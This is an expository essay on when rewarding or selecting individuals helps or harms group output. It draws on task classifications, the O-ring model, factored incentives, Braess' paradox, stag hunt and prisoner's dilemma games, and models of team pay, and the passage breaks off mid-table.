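# Modular and interdependent group tasks: when rewarding or selecting individuals helps the group and when it harms it

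## Tasks that add up and tasks in which members affect one another

In a group task, several members produce one joint result, such as a day's count of processed forms, a race time or the egg output of a cage of hens. The task is modular if the result is a sum of parts that each depend on one member's action alone. It is interdependent if a member's action changes what other members produce or which action is best for them. Economists, psychologists, biologists and organizational researchers have all studied this difference because it determines how far individual performance records can guide decisions about whom to pay, promote, hire or breed from. The members with the best individual records make up the best group in a modular task, but they may not in an interdependent one, where rewarding individual output can even lower the group's output.

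When four clerks each type a separate pile of paper forms into a database, a clerk who speeds up by 20 forms an hour adds exactly 20 to the hourly total, no matter who the other clerks are. In a sprint relay, the outgoing runner has to start moving before the baton arrives, and the right moment to start depends on how fast the incoming runner is approaching. A runner who starts a stride early may record a faster leg but never receive the baton, so that runner's time alone can't show whether the start was good.

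### The sum and the two ways it fails

The modular case fits a short formula:

G = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

G is the group's output and n is the number of members. Member 1's action is x₁, for instance how fast to type and how carefully to check, and f₁ is the rule that turns this action into member 1's output. The rules can differ between members, since one clerk gets through more forms than another with the same effort. In this formula, each member's output depends only on that member's own action. A change in x₁ that raises f₁ by 20 therefore raises G by 20, whatever the other members are doing.

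The formula can fail when there is a spillover, an effect of one member's action on the output of others. Suppose two clerks draw their forms from a shared tray. The first clerk can enter 100 forms an hour by taking them as they come, or 120 by picking out the easy ones. The second clerk enters 100 an hour from an ordinary mix but only 70 when the easy forms are gone. Picking raises the first clerk's count by 20 but lowers the total from 200 to 190. Spillovers can also be positive. A clerk who stops to answer a colleague's question enters a few fewer forms but may help the colleague enter many more.

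If the loss is 30 forms whatever the second clerk does, the total still splits into one amount per clerk, because a manager can count the loss against the clerk who caused it. Picking forms is then worth 90 forms, and taking them as they come is worth 100. But the tally on each desk does not show these amounts.

An interaction effect is the part of a group's output that depends on a combination of members' actions, so it cannot be divided into one amount per member. Suppose two relay runners each plan for an early or a late exchange, and the team gains one second if their plans match and nothing if they do not. If each runner's choice had a fixed credit, there would be four credits, and the gain in each case would be the sum of two of them. The two matched cases together would include all four credits, and so would the two mismatched cases, so both pairs would have the same total. But the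 matched cases total two seconds and the mismatched cases total zero, so no such credits exist.

The same reasoning yields a general test for two members, where a prime marks a changed action:

[G(x₁′, x₂′) − G(x₁, x₂′)] − [G(x₁′, x₂) − G(x₁, x₂)]

The left-hand bracket is the group's gain from member 1's change when member 2 has also changed, and the right-hand bracket is the gain when member 2 has not. If the difference between them is zero for every pair of actions, the members' effects add. For the relay runners the difference is two seconds, because switching from early to late gains a second if the partner has also switched and loses a second if the partner has not.

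Researchers sometimes infer an interaction between members' skills when a weighted sum of those skills would explain the result. In *Coordination and Collective Performance*, Allsop, Vaitkus and colleagues (2016) argue that a rally team's effectiveness is not a linear combination of the driver's and navigator's skills, because excellent navigation with poor driving is unlikely to give the same result as excellent driving with poor navigation. But a sum in which driving counts for more would also produce that difference. A sum would be inadequate only if better directions were more useful to a driver who can act on them at speed, which is plausible in rally driving but is a further claim.

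### Three older classifications

Psychologists came to the subject by asking how much a group ought to be able to do, given its members. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers had often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they have the ability to accomplish. His later classification, from 1972, sorts tasks partly by the rule that turns individual performances into a group performance. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, set out the three rules that have drawn most of the research:

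- In an additive task the group's performance is the sum of its members' performances, as when several people pull a weight.
- In a disjunctive task it equals the performance of the best member, as when a group must settle on one solution to a problem.
- In a conjunctive task it equals the performance of the weakest member. A roped party of climbers moves only as fast as its slowest climber.

The effect of group size depends on the rule. For members of equal ability, doubling the size of an additive group doubles its potential. If each member of a disjunctive group has an even chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% with two members and 87.5% with three, but a twenty-first member raises it by less than one in a million. In a conjunctive task, extra members can only lower the group's potential, because each newcomer may be the weakest.

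The additive rule corresponds to the modular formula. The other two rules contain interaction effects, since the group's gain from one member's improvement depends on how good the rest are. For example, a climbing party that has to wait for its last climber gains nothing from a faster leader. But an additive task is modular only if members perform together as they would alone, which Steiner's scheme treats as a separate matter. Brainstorming is additive by rule, because the group's score is the number of different ideas its members produce. When the members sit in one room, though, only one can speak at a time, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that this blocking is the main reason such groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working in separate rooms. Members therefore have a negative spillover on one another, even though the group's score is still a sum.

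The sociologist James Thompson looked at the flow of work rather than the score. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) quotes his 1967 scheme at length. In pooled interdependence, an organization's branches may have no contact with one another, yet each contributes to the whole and depends on its support. In sequential interdependence, one plant makes parts that another assembles. In reciprocal interdependence, each unit's outputs become inputs for the other, as with an airline's operations and maintenance departments. Thompson ranked the three in this order of increasing complexity, and the more complex types take more effort to coordinate. Common rules are enough for pooled work, while reciprocal work requires the units to adjust to each other continually.

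Carliss Baldwin, a scholar of organization design, has translated the distinction between pooled, sequential and reciprocal work into grids that list the same tasks along the rows and the columns, with a cross wherever the row's task depends on the column's. In pooled work, no crosses link the two units, and she equates this with a modular structure. In sequential work, there is a narrow one-way link from the upstream unit to the downstream one. In reciprocal work, the crosses run both ways, and engineers call the structure integral because it cannot be separated into modules.

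Thompson's categories match the modular formula less closely than these grids suggest. His pooled branches exchange no work, but he added that the failure of any one of them can threaten the whole, and in Baldwin's reading their products may be worth more together than apart. For example, a firm that makes printers at one plant and ink at another moves no work between the plants, but its revenue still has an interaction effect. Sequential work fits better, as a one-way spillover. If a parts plant raises its output by letting quality slip, the resulting costs appear in the assembly plant's figures. Thompson was also describing branches and plants. Raveendran and colleagues point out that he did not apply his terms to people within a team, though later writers often have.

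Raveendran and her co-authors prefer a definition of interdependence between tasks from Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012), in *Organization Design*. Two tasks are interdependent if the value of performing each one differs according to whether anyone performs the other. The definition covers the printers and the ink, and allows for dependence in one direction. It leaves out who does the work, which is useful because one person can hold two tasks that depend on each other.

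Both schemes sort tasks into kinds, but Herbert Simon, in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, treated interdependence as a matter of degree. He called a system decomposable when its parts do not affect one another, and nearly decomposable when the interactions between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, after several hours they have evened out within each room but still differ between rooms, and after several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In Simon's table of heat-flow rates, the coefficient is 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 between cubicles on either side of a room wall.

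Simon drew two general propositions from this. Over a short period, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, each part depends on the others only in aggregate, as a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door and not on that of any one cubicle. He thought departments in an organization work much like the rooms. If so, an analyst using monthly figures may treat two departments as modular with little error, even though each shapes the conditions in which the other works over several years.

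### A matter of degree, and of how the work is divided

Whether an interaction is weak enough to ignore depends on how the loss it causes other members compares with the individual's gain. In the shared tray example, picking out easy forms raised the first clerk's count by 20 and lowered the second's by 30. If it had lowered the second's by only 10, the total would have risen to 210, and a manager who paid by individual count would have benefited even though the task was still interdependent.

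The goal of a task does not determine how much members affect one another either. If the clerks work from separate piles, they no longer affect one another's work, though they are filling the same database. The organizational psychologist Ruth Wageman made this point about manufacturing in a 1995 field study of repair teams at Xerox that Raveendran and colleagues discuss. A firm can have workers with distinct skills each complete one input independently, train everyone in everything and have them work on the whole product together, or mix the two. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a similar choice for the roped party of climbers. If the stronger climbers go ahead, fix ropes and help the others over the hard passages, the party is no longer limited to what its weakest member could manage alone.

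Small physical details, like a reorganization, can change how much group members affect one another. Allsop and colleagues had pairs of students move plastic balls, 6 centimetres across, from a container into a tube as quickly and accurately as they could. In one condition the tube's opening was 15.5 centimetres wide, so both partners could drop a ball at once. In the other it was 7.5 centimetres wide and admitted one ball at a time, so when it was good for each partner to arrive depended on the other's timing. The goal and the movements were otherwise the same.

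This freedom has limits. As Raveendran and colleagues note, Wageman's argument assumes work that can be separated fairly easily, and some work can't be. The surest way to remove dependence between people is to give the linked tasks to one person. A single runner could cover all 400 metres of a sprint relay without a handover, but four fresh sprinters are faster, even with three exchanges. Often, the same division of work that improves performance also makes people depend on one another.

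### Incentives, selection and the score they share

Incentives and selection are two broad ways to get more from a group. Incentives change what existing members do. An individual incentive rewards a member's own output, a group incentive rewards the group's, and a mixed incentive rewards both. Selection changes who the members are. Individual-level selection keeps, copies or breeds from the members with the best individual scores, and group-level selection does the same with whole groups according to their joint result. Poultry breeders can use selection because, unlike an incentive, it doesn't depend on members being able to respond to it. In a workplace, one measure can act as both an incentive and a form of selection, since a bonus for individual sales changes how current staff behave and may also affect who applies and who leaves.

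Rewards can make people depend on one another even when their tasks are separate. If clerks who type separately receive a bonus based on their total output, each clerk's pay depends on how much the others type, but the typing itself remains separate. Organizational researchers call this reward interdependence, and studies of teams do not always distinguish it from task interdependence.

Incentives and selection have the same measurement problem when they are based on individual scores. In an interdependent task, a member's score includes some of what others did to that member but omits what the member did to them. The score therefore overrates a member who lowers others' output and underrates those whose output is lowered. If the two clerks at the shared tray are paid by their counts, the first has a reason to pick out the easy forms. If the manager leaves pay alone and dismisses whoever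 has the lower count, the group keeps a clerk who reduces its output by 10 forms an hour and loses one who would enter 100 at any other tray. This second mistake can happen even if neither clerk changes their behavior in response to how they are judged.

A modular task avoids this problem, but individual scores, though meaningful, may not be available. When several people pull on one rope, their pulls may add up, but only the total can be measured. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck define social loafing as the drop in effort that occurs when nobody can identify a member's contribution, and additive tasks give members ample opportunity for it.

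### From types of task to measured features

The literature gives poor guidance to anyone who sets a score and wants to look up which kind of task it applies to. Raveendran and colleagues began from 397 journal articles with some form of the word "interdependence" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found the concept poorly defined for one so central to its field. Similarly, in *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 classifications of tasks in general and found that each was plausible on its own but that they did not fit together.

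They trace the misfit to three sources. Some classifications describe the materials and goal of a task, while others describe the behaviour or abilities it requires. Some come from short laboratory exercises and others from real jobs. The classifications also differ in the detail they require, from broad headings such as "production" or "discussion" to an exact count of the actions involved. One scheme can therefore group two tasks that another separates. Joseph McGrath's widely used 1984 typology puts a crossword and an algebra problem in the same category because both have correct answers. A scheme that Ilze Zigurs and colleagues published in 1999 separates them because the solver of a crossword is unsure which words will fit a clue.

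Hu and colleagues replaced task types with numerical dimensions. They started from 71 pilot questions and kept 24 dimensions, drawn from five earlier frameworks, that describe a task's general design and suit laboratory work. These include whether a task has an objectively correct answer and whether it calls for doing as much as possible. The team then collected 102 tasks from published studies and had 121 trained online workers rate them on 23 of the dimensions, with about 23 ratings per task. The researchers themselves coded the remaining dimension, whether members pursue different interests. Averaging the ratings gives each task 24 numbers between 0 and 1, which can be used to calculate how much any two tasks differ. When the team later tested groups on 20 of the tasks, McGrath's categories predicted the groups' advantage over individuals no better than ignoring the task.

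The numbers are people's impressions and need careful interpretation. Most questions allowed only yes or no, so a value of 0.5 can mean either that a feature is half present, which is roughly how Hu and colleagues read it, or that the raters disagreed about whether it was present at all.

None of the 24 dimensions measures interdependence. The closest measures whether it is efficient and useful for members to work on discrete parts of the activity, which is Steiner's distinction between divisible and unitary tasks. A task can meet this criterion whether or not its parts affect one another, and the work at the Keokuk and Tucumcari plants would meet it easily. Hu and colleagues also leave out Steiner's conjunctive and disjunctive rules, incentive structures and group composition, reasoning that these go beyond a task's materials and goal. That boundary is reasonable for a map of tasks, but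 it means that a task's position on the map is not enough to determine whether individual scores will serve the group.

Calling a task "interdependent" does not specify who affects whom, whether the effect helps or harms, how large it is relative to the individual gains at stake, or whether dividing the work differently would remove it. The roped climbers and the clerks who share a tray both do interdependent tasks. Under the conjunctive rule, a coach who makes one climber faster can never slow the party down, and at worst the effort is wasted. But a manager who raises the first clerk's count by 20 may reduce the office's output by 10 forms an hour.

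## Theory: when the individually best action is also best for the group

Whether a manager can safely leave members to raise their own scores depends on how those scores relate to the group's output. In a modular task, the two rise together. Let x₁* be the action that gives member 1 the largest possible value of f₁, x₂* the action that does the same for member 2's part, and so on. Whatever the members do instead, no part can exceed its own maximum, so adding up the parts gives

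f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≤ f₁(x₁*) + f₂(x₂*) + … + fₙ(xₙ*)

The right-hand side is the group's output when each member does what is best for their own part, and no other combination of actions produces more. Conversely, if any member falls short of their own maximum, that member can raise the total without anyone else changing what they do, so the group's output is not yet at its maximum.

In such a task, the members with the best individual records make up the best group, because replacing any of them with someone less productive lowers the sum.

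The proof depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. First, each member must be free to choose any action, whatever the others choose. If two clerks both type fastest at the office's only good computer, they can't both reach their maximum, even if neither disturbs the other. Second, each member's score must be that member's part of the sum. The tallies of the clerks at the shared tray don't meet this condition.

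### When output is a product

Additivity is enough for individual and group interests to agree, but it is not necessary. The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake at any one of several tasks can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Expected output is

y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

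Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker on each. The amount of capital is k, the exponent α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Worker 1's skill, q₁, is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. A skill of 0.95 may mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. Kremer assumes that one worker's mistakes do not make another's more likely.

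With capital and the number of tasks fixed, only the product of the workers' skills varies. Suppose a worker in a two-person firm improves from 0.6 to 0.8. The product rises by 0.18 if the partner's skill is 0.9, and by 0.10 if it is 0.5. The size of the gain depends on the partner, but the improvement never does harm. In any firm, a better worker raises the product unless a colleague's skill is zero, in which case the product stays at zero.

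The earlier proof still works when the group's output is the product of the workers' terms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm, so raising each worker's own term raises output. More generally, the individually best action is also best for the group whenever each member's score depends only on that member's action and the group's output rises with every score.

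Interaction still affects who should work with whom. Suppose two workers with a skill of 0.9 and two with a skill of 0.5 form two pairs. Under Kremer's rule, pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. In Kremer's model, firms whose other workers are highly skilled gain the most from hiring another skilled worker, so they outbid other firms and workers of equal skill end up together.

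Pairing stronger workers with weaker ones is best instead when one worker serves as a backup for another. Kremer's example is a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. If the skills of 0.9 and 0.5 are now each pilot's chance of success, a flight fails only when both pilots fail. Like-with-like pairs then give an expected 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 successful flights out of two, and mixed pairs give 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90. A better pilot still improves any crew, but individual skill records are not enough to determine which crew should have that pilot.

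The choice is even more complicated when some roles matter more than others. Kremer notes that if an orchestra's quality depends more on its violinist than on its cellist, the second-best musician may belong in the best orchestra as a cellist or in the second-best as a violinist, depending on the other musicians' skills.

### Aligned measures

The O-ring function and the modular sum share a property that does not depend on either formula. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a system factored if a change by one member alone raises that member's score when, and only when, it raises the group's output. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a longer treatment of the same theory, states this as an equality of signs. Leaving out its notation for time, the condition is

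sgn[gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x)] = sgn[G(x′) − G(x)]

Here gᵢ is member i's score, x and x′ are two combinations of actions that differ only in what member i does, and sgn indicates whether a number is positive, zero or negative. The sizes of the two changes can differ.

A measure is aligned if it rises only when the member's change of action also raises the group's output. A score fixed at zero is aligned because it never rises, but it gives members no reason to improve. Factoredness also requires the score to rise whenever the member's change helps the group.

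Individual scores that add up to the group's output are not necessarily aligned with it, as the two clerks' tallies show. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives rush-hour traffic as an example. Total travel time would drop if every driver's journey became faster, but each driver chooses only their own route, and most of the delay that choice causes falls on other people.

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the problem with six travellers and two highways between the same two towns. Each highway has a narrow stretch and a wide one. The cost to each traveller is 10 times the number of travellers on a narrow stretch, and 50 plus the number of travellers on a wide stretch. With three travellers on each highway, each traveller's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83. A new link then lets travellers use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones, at a cost to each of 10 plus the number of travellers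 on the link.

The first traveller to try the new link lowers their own cost from 83 to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. This adds 10 units to the cost of each of the three people on the other highway, and the total for all six rises from 498 to 524. When a second traveller switches from that other highway, each of the three possible routes has two travellers and everyone's cost is 92. In this situation, known as Braess' paradox, nobody can lower their cost by changing route alone, though all six had lower costs before the link existed.

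Whether a score is aligned with output also depends on the period measured, so a score may be aligned with this week's output but not with this year's. In Wolpert and Tumer's data networks, for example, a routing decision can minimise the total cost of the traffic now on the network and still raise the cost of later traffic.

### Harm from spillovers and harm from getting stuck

Game theorists study such conflicts in small games, in which each player's payoff depends on the actions of all. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing alone, like the final pattern of traffic with two travellers on each route. For two members who each choose between action 0 and action 1, the test for an interaction effect becomes a single number, the second difference:

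D = G(1,1) − G(1,0) − G(0,1) + G(0,0)

D is zero when the members' effects add. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt show why D is useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, action 1 is to cooperate and action 0 is to defect. In the stag hunt, action 1 is to hunt stag and action 0 is to hunt hare. In both games, the group's output is the sum of the two payoffs.

| Who takes action 1 | Prisoner's dilemma payoffs | Total | Stag hunt payoffs | Total |
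|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members | 3 and 3 | 6 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| Member 1 only | 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| Member 2 only | 4 and 0 | 4 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 and 3 | 6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, D = 6 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 0. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers a member's own payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3, so it adds 2 to the total. But each member does better by defecting, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It leaves both with 1 when they could have had 3, which makes the game a social dilemma. The harm comes entirely from the spillover, because the cooperator's own payoff doesn't include the 3 points the partner gains.

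D is zero here because of these particular payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the totals would be 6, 5, 5 and 2, and D would be −2.

Spillovers do not always cause a conflict. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) describes a game called Prisoner's Delight, in which a player receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only the partner cooperates, 1 for cooperating alone and 0 if neither does. Whatever the partner does, cooperating adds 1 point to the player's own payoff and 2 to the partner's. The spillover is positive, and the individually best action is also best for the pair.

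In all these cases, let a be the effect of an action on the member who takes it and b its effect on everyone else. The member gains if a is positive, and the group gains if a + b is positive. An action can help one and harm the other only if a and b have opposite signs and b is larger in size. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has a = −1 and b = 3. When the first clerk picks out easy forms, a = 20 and b = −30.

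The individually best action is less likely to be best for the group when members choose how much to do and not just whether to do it. Suppose effort e is worth 10e − e² to a member and 4e to a colleague. The member stops at e = 5, where slightly more effort would no longer benefit the member but would still help the colleague, so the best level for the pair is higher, at e = 7. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) proves a general version for members in identical positions whose payoffs vary smoothly with their actions. At an equilibrium, members do too little if their actions have positive spillovers and too much if the spillovers are negative.

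The stag hunt poses a different difficulty, because whether one member's switch to stag helps the group depends on what the partner does. The story comes from Rousseau, and the payoffs used here come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). A hunter can catch a hare alone, worth 3, but needs a partner to catch a stag, worth 4 to each. The group total is 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does, and 6 if neither does, so the second difference is D = 8 − 3 − 3 + 6 = 8. Switching to stag lowers the total by 3 if the partner is hunting hare and raises it by 5 if the partner is already hunting stag.

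Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunter gains nothing by abandoning the partner. But two hare hunters are stuck, because whoever switches first goes from 3 to 0. This coordination failure requires no selfishness beyond preferring 3 to 0, and caution makes it more likely. Hunting stag is better on average only if the chance that the partner will join in exceeds three quarters, so a hunter who thinks the chances are even will hunt hare.

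### Why selection can get stuck too

The same difficulty arises even if the hunters do not calculate. Evolutionary game theory, as Mailath (1998) describes it, assumes that more successful behaviour tends to become more common, so it can model selection among individuals as well as learning. Suppose members of a large population meet at random. Hare hunters always earn 3, while stag hunters earn 4 times the share of stag hunters in the population. If that share is below three quarters, hare hunters do better, and keeping the most successful individuals eliminates stag hunting. Everyone then earns 3, although they would each earn 4 if all hunted stag.

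Random changes of behaviour will eventually move such a population from one equilibrium to the other. But Skyrms reports that when these changes are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. The same happens when the hunters are arranged in a circle and meet only their neighbours, except that the population approaches this long-run pattern much faster.

The results improve when hunters can learn whom to meet. In a model by Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle, a rewarding encounter makes another meeting with the same partner more likely, so stag hunters end up meeting mainly one another. If hunters learn whom to meet much faster than they change strategy, and occasionally copy the most successful member of the group, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag. If they instead choose the best reply to their last partner's action, stag hunters and hare hunters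 remain two separate classes.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another. Two players who each cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on, expect a total of 7.5 each. If one such player meets someone who always defects, the conditional cooperator expects 4 and the defector expects 7. Two players who always defect expect 5 each. Mutual cooperation is now stable, but so is mutual defection. The second difference in the pair's total payoff is 0 for a single round and 3 over the whole series.

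Skills or efforts can interact positively without creating a trap. In Kremer's basic model, skills interact positively, yet any one worker's improvement still raises output. Cooper and John define strategic complementarity as more effort by others raising the return to one's own. This is necessary but not sufficient for their model to have several equilibria in which all members make equal efforts. A member's best effort must also, at some point, rise by at least as much as the effort of everyone else.

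When several such equilibria exist and effort benefits others, everyone prefers the one with the most effort. The clearest case is production that depends on the lowest effort in the group, which experimenters study with weakest-link games. If everyone else makes a low effort, a member who works harder adds nothing to output and ends up worse off. Any level of effort, from zero up to the level that is best for all, is then an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

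The same can happen in Kremer's model when skill depends on education, which workers must pay for. If employers can judge skill only by an imperfect test, a worker's wage depends partly on how educated other workers are. If complementarity is strong enough, two countries with identical people could settle at different levels of education.

### When members must take different roles

In the stag hunt, the members do best by doing the same thing, but many groups need their members to do different things. Wolpert and Tumer describe two routers, devices that forward data, with one packet each to send. Each router can use a shared link or a link of its own. A router's own link costs 2. The shared link costs x³ in total when x packets cross it, which is 1 for one packet and 8 for two. The total cost is therefore 8 if both routers use the shared link, 4 if neither does and 3 if only one does.

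If action 1 is to use the shared link and output is the negative of the total cost, then D = −8 + 3 + 3 − 4 = −6. The negative sign means that one router's use of the shared link makes the other's use of it less valuable. When both routers are using their second links, either can lower the total cost from 4 to 3 by switching alone, but switching at the same time raises it to 8. An aligned measure guarantees only that a change helps if the others stay as they are.

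Wolpert and Tumer attribute the failure to the fact that each router lacks information about what the other will do. Two routers with the same rule and the same information will always make the same choice, so they never reach the total of 3. Randomizing the choice helps only a little. If each router independently takes the shared link with the best possible probability, one in six, the expected total is about 3.83.

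Members can also settle into the wrong roles. Suppose a rally crew scores 10 points if member 1 drives and member 2 navigates, 6 if they swap, and nothing if both try to drive or both try to navigate. A crew that scores 6 is stuck even if both members care only about the crew's points, because either one would bring the score to zero by changing roles alone. A selector who ranks candidates only by their driving may also choose two good drivers who can't navigate.

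D is −16 when action 1 means driving for both members. It would be +16 for the same crew if action 1 meant driving for member 1 and navigating for member 2. Relabeling the actions can therefore change the sign of the second difference, but not whether it is zero.

### Why identical interests are not enough

In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff, such as an equal share of the group's output. Each player's payoff is therefore aligned with the group's by definition. The group's best outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, because no player can get a higher payoff by changing their action.

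Equal sharing removes the conflict in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each member receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does, so cooperating always raises a member's own payoff by 1. In the stag hunt, equal shares are 4 each for two stag hunters, 1.5 each when only one hunts stag and 3 each for two hare hunters. Switching alone from hare to stag still lowers a member's payoff, from 3 to 1.5, so the pair can remain stuck hunting hare. But sharing reduces the risk of hunting stag, which is now the better choice if the chance that the partner will join in exceeds three eighths, half the previous threshold.

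Potential games extend this reasoning to players who receive different payoffs. In these games, a single function P tracks the gain to any player who changes action alone. In an exact potential game, P changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. In an ordinal potential game, P need only rise when the payoff rises. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) shows that the equilibria in which players do not randomise are the same as if everyone received P as their payoff. It also shows that if the number of action combinations is finite and players switch one at a time to actions that raise their own payoffs, P rises at every step, so they can never return to an earlier combination and must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

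That equilibrium need not be good for the group, because P may differ from the group's output. In the prisoner's dilemma, minus the number of cooperators is an exact potential, and it is highest when both players defect. In the stag hunt, P can be 0 when both players hunt hare, −3 when only one hunts stag, and −2 when both hunt stag. Both equilibria are peaks, since P falls if either player switches alone. P is higher when both hunt hare, even though the total payoff is higher when both hunt stag.

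If individual scores are factored, the group's output is an ordinal potential, so any change a member makes alone that improves their own score also raises output. The process stops only when no member can raise output further by changing alone. The result may be only a local maximum, as with the rally crew at 6 points. Larger groups may have many such stopping points, which researchers picture as the peaks of a rugged landscape.

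In a two-member, two-action task, such a trap requires an interaction effect. Suppose neither member can raise output above G(0,0) by changing alone, so G(1,0) and G(0,1) are no larger than G(0,0). If the interaction D is zero, then G(1,1) = G(1,0) + G(0,1) − G(0,0), which can't exceed G(0,0) either, so the members are already at the best outcome. With factored scores and no interaction, improvements made one at a time therefore always lead to the highest group output.

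Limited information can also prevent coordination. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, note that people with fully shared interests have an automatic incentive to cooperate, but only as far as the costs and limits of communication allow. For example, the two routers would still collide if both cared only about their total cost.

In a large group, members may be unable to tell which of their actions help. Suppose 100 clerks are each scored on the office total, and each clerk's hourly count varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 forms. The total then has a standard deviation of 100. A clerk who tries a method that adds 5 forms an hour needs about 100 times as many hours to detect the gain in the office total as in a personal count. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes a family of alternatives. Any score equal to the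 group's output minus an amount that the member can't affect is still factored, and subtracting a well-chosen amount removes much of the noise. Marginal-contribution rewards are based on this idea.

The table below assumes that each member maximises their own score, taking the others' actions as given.

| Structure | Does the group reach its best outcome? | If not, why |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Yes, if each score is the member's own part of the sum and members can choose freely | |
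| Positive spillover | Sometimes: yes in Prisoner's Delight, no in the prisoner's dilemma | Members do too little, because their scores omit the benefit to others |
| Negative spillover | Sometimes: yes if the member's gain exceeds the others' loss, no at the shared tray | Members do too much, because their scores omit the harm to others |
| Complementary actions | Yes for skill in the basic O-ring model, but not reliably in the stag hunt | An inferior outcome can be stable, because changing alone makes things worse |
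| Different roles | Not reliably, even with identical interests | Members may choose the same role, or settle in the wrong roles and be unable to leave them one at a time |

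## Theory: paying individuals, paying groups and paying marginal contributions

An employer who wants to pay people for what they produce has to know how much each person produced. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) argued that for some work no such amounts exist. They defined team production as production that uses several types of resources and whose product is "not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource". Their example is two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The employer can't determine how much either man contributed from the weight they load in a day.

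Suppose two loaders together move 100 crates a day, while either alone could move 20. If either one left, the firm would move 80 fewer crates, but it can't pay each of them for 80 crates when they move only 100 between them. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a reply to Alchian and Demsetz, distinguishes this impossibility from the practical difficulty of measuring what each person does. When people pull on one rope, a gauge at each pair of hands would solve the measurement problem, but no gauge could divide the 60 extra crates that the loaders move only when they work together.

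A loader on a team who slacks bears only part of the loss, which encourages free riding. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one person monitor the others' effort and keep whatever remains after paying them, which gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a review of incentive theory, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) point out that such monitoring may be expensive. The proposal also doesn't explain why so many companies belong to outside shareholders, who know little about the daily work.

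### How large a spillover has to be

Even when individual records exist, spillovers can make them a poor basis for pay. A small model shows how large the spillovers must be before group pay does better. Each of n members chooses an effort x, which costs that member x²/2, so every further unit of effort is more tiring than the last. Member i's recorded output, in the same units as the cost, is

yᵢ = a × (own effort) + b × (sum of the other members' efforts)

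One unit of a member's effort adds a to that member's own record and b to the record of each of the other n − 1 members, so it adds m = a + (n − 1)b to the group's output. Here a is positive, while b may be positive or negative. Records are measured from a base level, so they can fall below zero.

A member works until the next bit of effort costs as much as it earns, and with this cost function that happens when x equals the earnings from one unit of effort. This gives three levels of effort:

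- Efficient effort, which maximises output minus the cost of effort, is a + (n − 1)b.
- Pay for own recorded output leads to effort a.
- An equal share of the total leads to effort [a + (n − 1)b]/n.

Individual pay ignores a member's effect on colleagues. Group pay includes that effect, but when n members share the pay equally, each receives only 1/n of everything they add.

If all members choose the same effort x, the surplus per member is mx − x²/2. This is (m − x)²/2 below its maximum, so the better scheme is the one that brings effort closer to m. Individual pay misses by (n − 1) times the size of b, and group pay misses by (n − 1)m/n if m is positive. Individual pay therefore does better when

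n|b| < a + (n − 1)b

This simplifies to b < a if b is positive and to |b| < a/(2n − 1) if b is negative. When the harm is large enough to make m negative, nobody should work, and under group pay nobody has a reason to.

Individual pay thus remains better when members help each other a good deal, but not when they do each other more than slight harm. With positive spillovers, it is better until a member's effort adds as much to each colleague's record as to the member's own, whatever the size of the group. With negative spillovers, it is better only until the harm to each colleague's record reaches a/7 in a group of four, or a/99 in a group of 50. The table shows four cases with n = 4 and a = 1.

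| Spillover b | Efficient effort | Effort, individual pay | Effort, group pay | Best surplus per member | Surplus, individual pay | Surplus, group pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
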